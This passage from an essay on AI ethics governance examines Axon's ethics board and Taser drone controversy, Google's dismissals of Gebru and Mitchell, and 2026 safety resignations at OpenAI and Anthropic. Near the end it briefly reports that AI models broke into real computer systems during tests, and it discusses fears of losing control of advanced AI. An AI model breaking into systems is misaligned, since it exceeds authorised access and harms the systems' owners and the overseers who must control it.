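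In MIT Technology Review's collection, the writer Adam Greenfield said he could not imagine any recommendation from an advisory panel standing in the way of what the market demands. But in 2019 Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was too flawed and too biased for body cameras, and Axon kept the technology out of them. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected social media data and to support legislation on automatic licence plate readers. The members were judging their own work, but The Markup also attributes the face recognition decision to them. Axon may have given way easily because the technology was not yet good enough to sell with confidence. Even so, the advice affected a product line, which is better evidence that advisers can have influence than anything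 from Google's short-lived council.

Axon's proposal for drones armed with Tasers was a much harder test of its relationship with the board. The board spent more than a year considering a narrow pilot in which police would use the drones only where they might keep an officer from firing a gun. In spring 2022, members voted 8–4 against the pilot. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

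On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other public places. AI surveillance cameras there would help activate the drones. The board had never considered this use and had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired it, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required".

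Nine members of Axon's advisory board resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time, they could not accept that Axon had rushed to embrace armed drones linked to surveillance while the board was urging it not to act hastily, and they objected that it had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon paused the project the same day.

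Smith defended himself in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, an Associated Press story published by MPR News. He said he had been "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman, and had wanted to start a public conversation about a possible solution. He regretted that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Axon later told shareholders that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in an estimated 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed, but it did not share the analysis with The Markup. Friedman replied to Smith that the drone was at least a couple of years away, so no emergency required Axon to jump "over the head of the board". That seems right to me as a matter of procedure, whatever the drone's merits, since a few weeks of consultation would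 have delayed nothing.

The pause did not permanently change Axon's direction. In September 2022 the company introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. When The Markup checked Axon's website a year later, it found no public reports from the council and no operating principles, and the old board's reports were gone. In April 2023 Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September 2023 it had no Taser drone for sale and described the idea as at an early stage.

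The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes alternatives to violence, submitted a proposal to stop the drone project and complained that Smith would not commit to heeding the new council either. The former board members kept the issue public with a January 2023 report, in which they called for rules that would require local lawmakers' approval for any such drones and have a human make every decision to use force.

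Axon's restraint on face recognition was also temporary. *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras in December 2025 with software that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Critics included a former chair of Axon's ethics board. Police1 reported that about 50 officers wore the cameras and were not told when the system found a match. Trained officers reviewed the possible matches instead.

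Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police did not have approval for the trial. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the police said they had to submit a privacy assessment but did not need permission. The city's police commission had reviewed the plan that September and raised no objection because it was only a test. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that a critic in the Edmonton Journal was still citing the advice of Axon's board against the trial six years after the board gave it. Critics could still use the advice in their arguments, but the board that could have pressed it on Axon from inside was gone by then.

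Axon's board had influence without formal power, but only while the chief executive was willing to listen. The members' resignation probably contributed to the pause, but nobody can say how much, because the announcement had also drawn wide criticism from others. Members can resign only once, and doing so left Axon free to appoint a weaker body. Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned, concluded that "law needs to be a backstop", because ethics does not bind a company that has money to make.

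The case also complicates Jones's contrast between friendly boards and antagonists. Friedman and his colleagues were effective critics in June 2022 partly because they had spent years advising Axon and knew what it had proposed, what they had advised and which promise it had broken. A contract could have made that promise binding without giving the board a veto. A company that would never let outsiders block a product might still sign a binding agreement to consult them before announcing one.

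### Arrangements with more force

Meta's Oversight Board has the kind of authority that Gregory and Selinger wanted, but only over content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, where it can overrule the company. In 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board* described it as the only ethics board that could make binding decisions in practice. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Because Meta funds the trust several years in advance, it cannot easily punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget, although it does appoint the trustees.

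Meta's Oversight Board can require the company to restore a post or take it down. Its recommendations on wider policy are only advice, and it cannot stop Meta from releasing an AI model. A board with similar powers at Axon could have ruled on individual uses of a Taser drone but could not have stopped the company from building it.

Outside auditors can supply the reliable information that part-time advisers often lack. *How to design an AI ethics board* suggests that a board could hire an audit firm to examine a particular AI model or the company's governance. It says that outside reviewers and the company's internal auditors would probably be the most objective sources a board can use. That would meet part of Jones's complaint, since checking the company would be somebody's main job. But auditors only report what they find, and the company's directors, who have the power to intervene, decide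 whether to act on it.

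## What ethics researchers inside a company can do

As co-leads of Google's Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell could find out what the company was doing without depending on briefings. They could talk to the engineers behind a product and object long before its launch. An outside adviser who meets the company four times a year is much less likely to catch a problem early.

Ethics researchers employed by a company answer to its managers. Google could tell its researchers not to publish, lock them out of their email and end their jobs. DeepMind Health's independent reviewers, by contrast, could speak to the press whenever they liked, and the most DeepMind could do was close their panel.

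### Gebru and the paper on language models

Gebru joined Google in 2018, already known for research showing that face recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. Mitchell had been there since November 2016. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (Hao, 2020) describes the team they led as one of the most diverse in AI.

In 2020 the two women, several Google colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that the models absorb racial and gender bias, that training them causes heavy carbon emissions, and that people could use them to spread disinformation. Google had a commercial interest in the subject. Schwab (2021) pointed out in *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*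 that the company used such models in almost every English-language search.

The authors had already submitted the paper to a conference when Google told them to withdraw it or remove the names of its employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the authors had not waited for the company's internal review and had ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. According to Information Age, employees who sided with Gebru said that Google's internal process had approved the paper before executives stepped in, and that the authors received no written feedback. Research papers are often criticized for leaving out recent work, as Dean criticized this one, but the usual remedy is to have the authors discuss it.

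Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and called for a more open process in future. If Google met her conditions, she would take her name off the paper. "If not then I can work on a last date," she wrote in a post quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, accusing Google of paying lip service to diversity. According to her account in Fortune (2020), managers told her that this email was "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" and ended her employment immediately. She announced her departure on 2 December.

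Dean told staff that Gebru had offered to resign and that Google had accepted. Gebru says Google fired her. By her account, she had only set conditions, which she meant to discuss after her holiday. The two sides largely agree about what she wrote. She raised the possibility of leaving and offered to work out a date, but Google picked one without her. If her managers also cited her email to colleagues, as she says, her departure looks much more like a dismissal than a resignation.

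About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter condemning the company's treatment of Gebru, slightly more than had signed the 2019 petition against Kay Coles James. The petition helped to close the council within days, but the letter did not get Gebru her job back. The paper still appeared in March 2021, with Gebru credited by name and Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

### The review of "sensitive topics"

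Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described broader controls on research at the company. Under a new procedure, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Three employees told Reuters that the policy began in June, about six months before the dispute over Gebru's paper.

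Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) also lists the oil industry, China, Israel, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services among the restricted subjects. Bias in Google's services was an obvious subject for its Ethical AI team. A senior manager told researchers who had written a study of recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges.

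Companies routinely check papers for trade secrets, as Google already did. Involving the public relations team before research starts is more worrying, because a researcher may drop an awkward question before there is a paper to suppress. The policy is also better evidence of Google's attitude to criticism than Gebru's departure is, since it applied to researchers whom nobody had accused of bad conduct.

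### Mitchell's dismissal

According to Capacity Media, Gebru and Mitchell had warned that Google was beginning to censor papers critical of its products. After Gebru left, Mitchell criticised the company on Twitter. She also used a script to search her corporate account for emails that she believed documented discrimination against Gebru, and downloaded them. An automated security system locked her out. Google opened an investigation on 19 January 2021 and fired her a month later.

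Google said that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security rules. Its statement, quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), said the violations included "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* reported that Mitchell announced the news with the words "I'm fired" and did not respond to a request for comment. Her side of the story therefore comes largely from what she had already said about censorship and Google's treatment of Gebru.

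Both accounts could be true. Mitchell may have broken the rules on data because she was collecting evidence of discrimination. Employees who want to prove discrimination usually need the company's documents, and the company decides who may copy them. It may have good reasons for its rules, including the privacy of other staff. But the rules also let the company dismiss inside critics for how they use the access that makes them well informed.

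Gebru's former team had asked Google to bring her back in a more senior position. Instead, Google put Marian Croak in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*, and told employees on a Thursday that it would change its policies on diversity and research. It fired Mitchell the next day. Dean said Google would change how it handled some employees' departures and reviewed papers on sensitive topics, and would report on its diversity goals to Alphabet's board every quarter. He was in effect admitting that the procedures needed work, though Google did not reverse its decision about Gebru.

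### How much the two departures prove

Critics say the two cases show that a company tolerates internal ethics work until it threatens the business. Gebru's history gives this some support. She kept her job at Google in 2019 after signing a public letter calling on Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, but lost it after criticising a technology that Google's own search engine relied on.

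A fight over one paper and another over an employee's conduct do not show that the team's other work had no effect. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and several colleagues had introduced "model cards", short documents that explain what an AI model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people, and Google did not force anyone out over those. The team's two most famous disputes are a poor basis for judging all its work, because dismissals make the news and a product that engineers quietly fix at a colleague's suggestion does not. But outsiders are just as unlikely to hear about a paper that its authors quietly softened, so they have no reason to assume that the unseen work went well.

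For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They found three main barriers to this work: companies put product launches ahead of ethics, they rewarded measurable goals although ethical progress is hard to measure, and they reorganised often, which broke up the working relationships ethics staff relied on. People who raised problems took considerable personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

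Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), with slightly more encouraging results. Ethics staff had little formal authority, but they could get product teams to act by presenting an ethical problem as a matter of product quality or future regulation. This narrowed their work, because they had trouble with any question that could not be put in those terms. A face recognition system that fails on darker skin is a defective product, and an engineer can agree to fix it without any interest in ethics. It is much harder to present the claim that language models have become too big as a quality problem.

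These findings suggest that the critics and their opponents are each right about a different part of the job. Ethics staff can often improve a product the company has decided to build, but they have much less say in whether to build it. But roughly 50 volunteers cannot represent the whole industry, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to. The researchers also relied on what ethics staff told them and did not measure how many products changed.

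### Leaving as a form of pressure

Before she lost her job, Gebru wrote to colleagues that change would not come from within and that they should look for ways to apply pressure from outside, Data Center Dynamics reported. In autumn 2026, several people at the leading AI companies reached similar conclusions. They worried mainly about losing control of very powerful AI rather than about bias in existing products, but they faced the same choice between staying and leaving.

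Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and was not on an ethics or safety team. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post in full. In it, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He thought American companies could agree to slow down together, and he urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of staying quiet.

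More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Neither company immediately answered the agency's questions, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for more cautious development. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) places the plan within the wider debate that Coxon's comments had started. The resignation may have hastened the plan, but the companies were already under pressure. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and over the summer models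 from both companies had broken into real computer systems during tests.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is closer to the Google cases, because safety was his job. In three and a half years there, he helped write the framework OpenAI uses to manage severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he said that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted it to adopt safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation, as Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that it does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Like Robinson, the people Ali and colleagues interviewed three years earlier had complained that launches took priority.

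That reply does not settle much, since a company can pause sometimes and still move too fast. Robinson's long service also gives his criticism some weight. The researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026), who knows him, called him highly pragmatic and took his departure as a sign that the problem was too deep to solve from inside. Less friendly commentators wanted people who resign on principle to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Disclosure would be useful, but being rich enough to leave does not make someone wrong about safety, and a critic who still holds shares may lose money by speaking out.

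The same article reports that OpenAI had just parted with three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Its explanation was very similar to Google's account of Mitchell's dismissal. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret. But he said the kind of information the three had handled mattered a great deal, and OpenAI had not explained that.

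On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked safety-minded staff to leave their companies. Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, granted that they had "access to vastly more information and resources than the public". But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He was open about his own interest in the outcome. He runs LawZero, a nonprofit developing safer AI, and wants these people to work there or at similar places.

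Joe Benton had already made such a move, leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR, which independently evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He hoped to show that independent checks were possible. His plan is more specific than a protest, but people are still needed inside the company. An outside evaluator has to get information from the company, and its work is easier if the staff there want it to succeed.

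Benton also described the usual case for staying, which is that less conscientious people will replace those who leave. This may well be true, but it would justify staying at almost any company, however badly it behaved. Anyone who relies on it needs to decide in advance what would make them resign. The argument is more persuasive for someone with a specific job that affects the product. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model Claude, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). An outside critic would find it very hard to have that kind of influence. Carlsmith showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he said he spoke only for himself.

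Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon without resigning. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees worried more (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Their statements made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy former employee.
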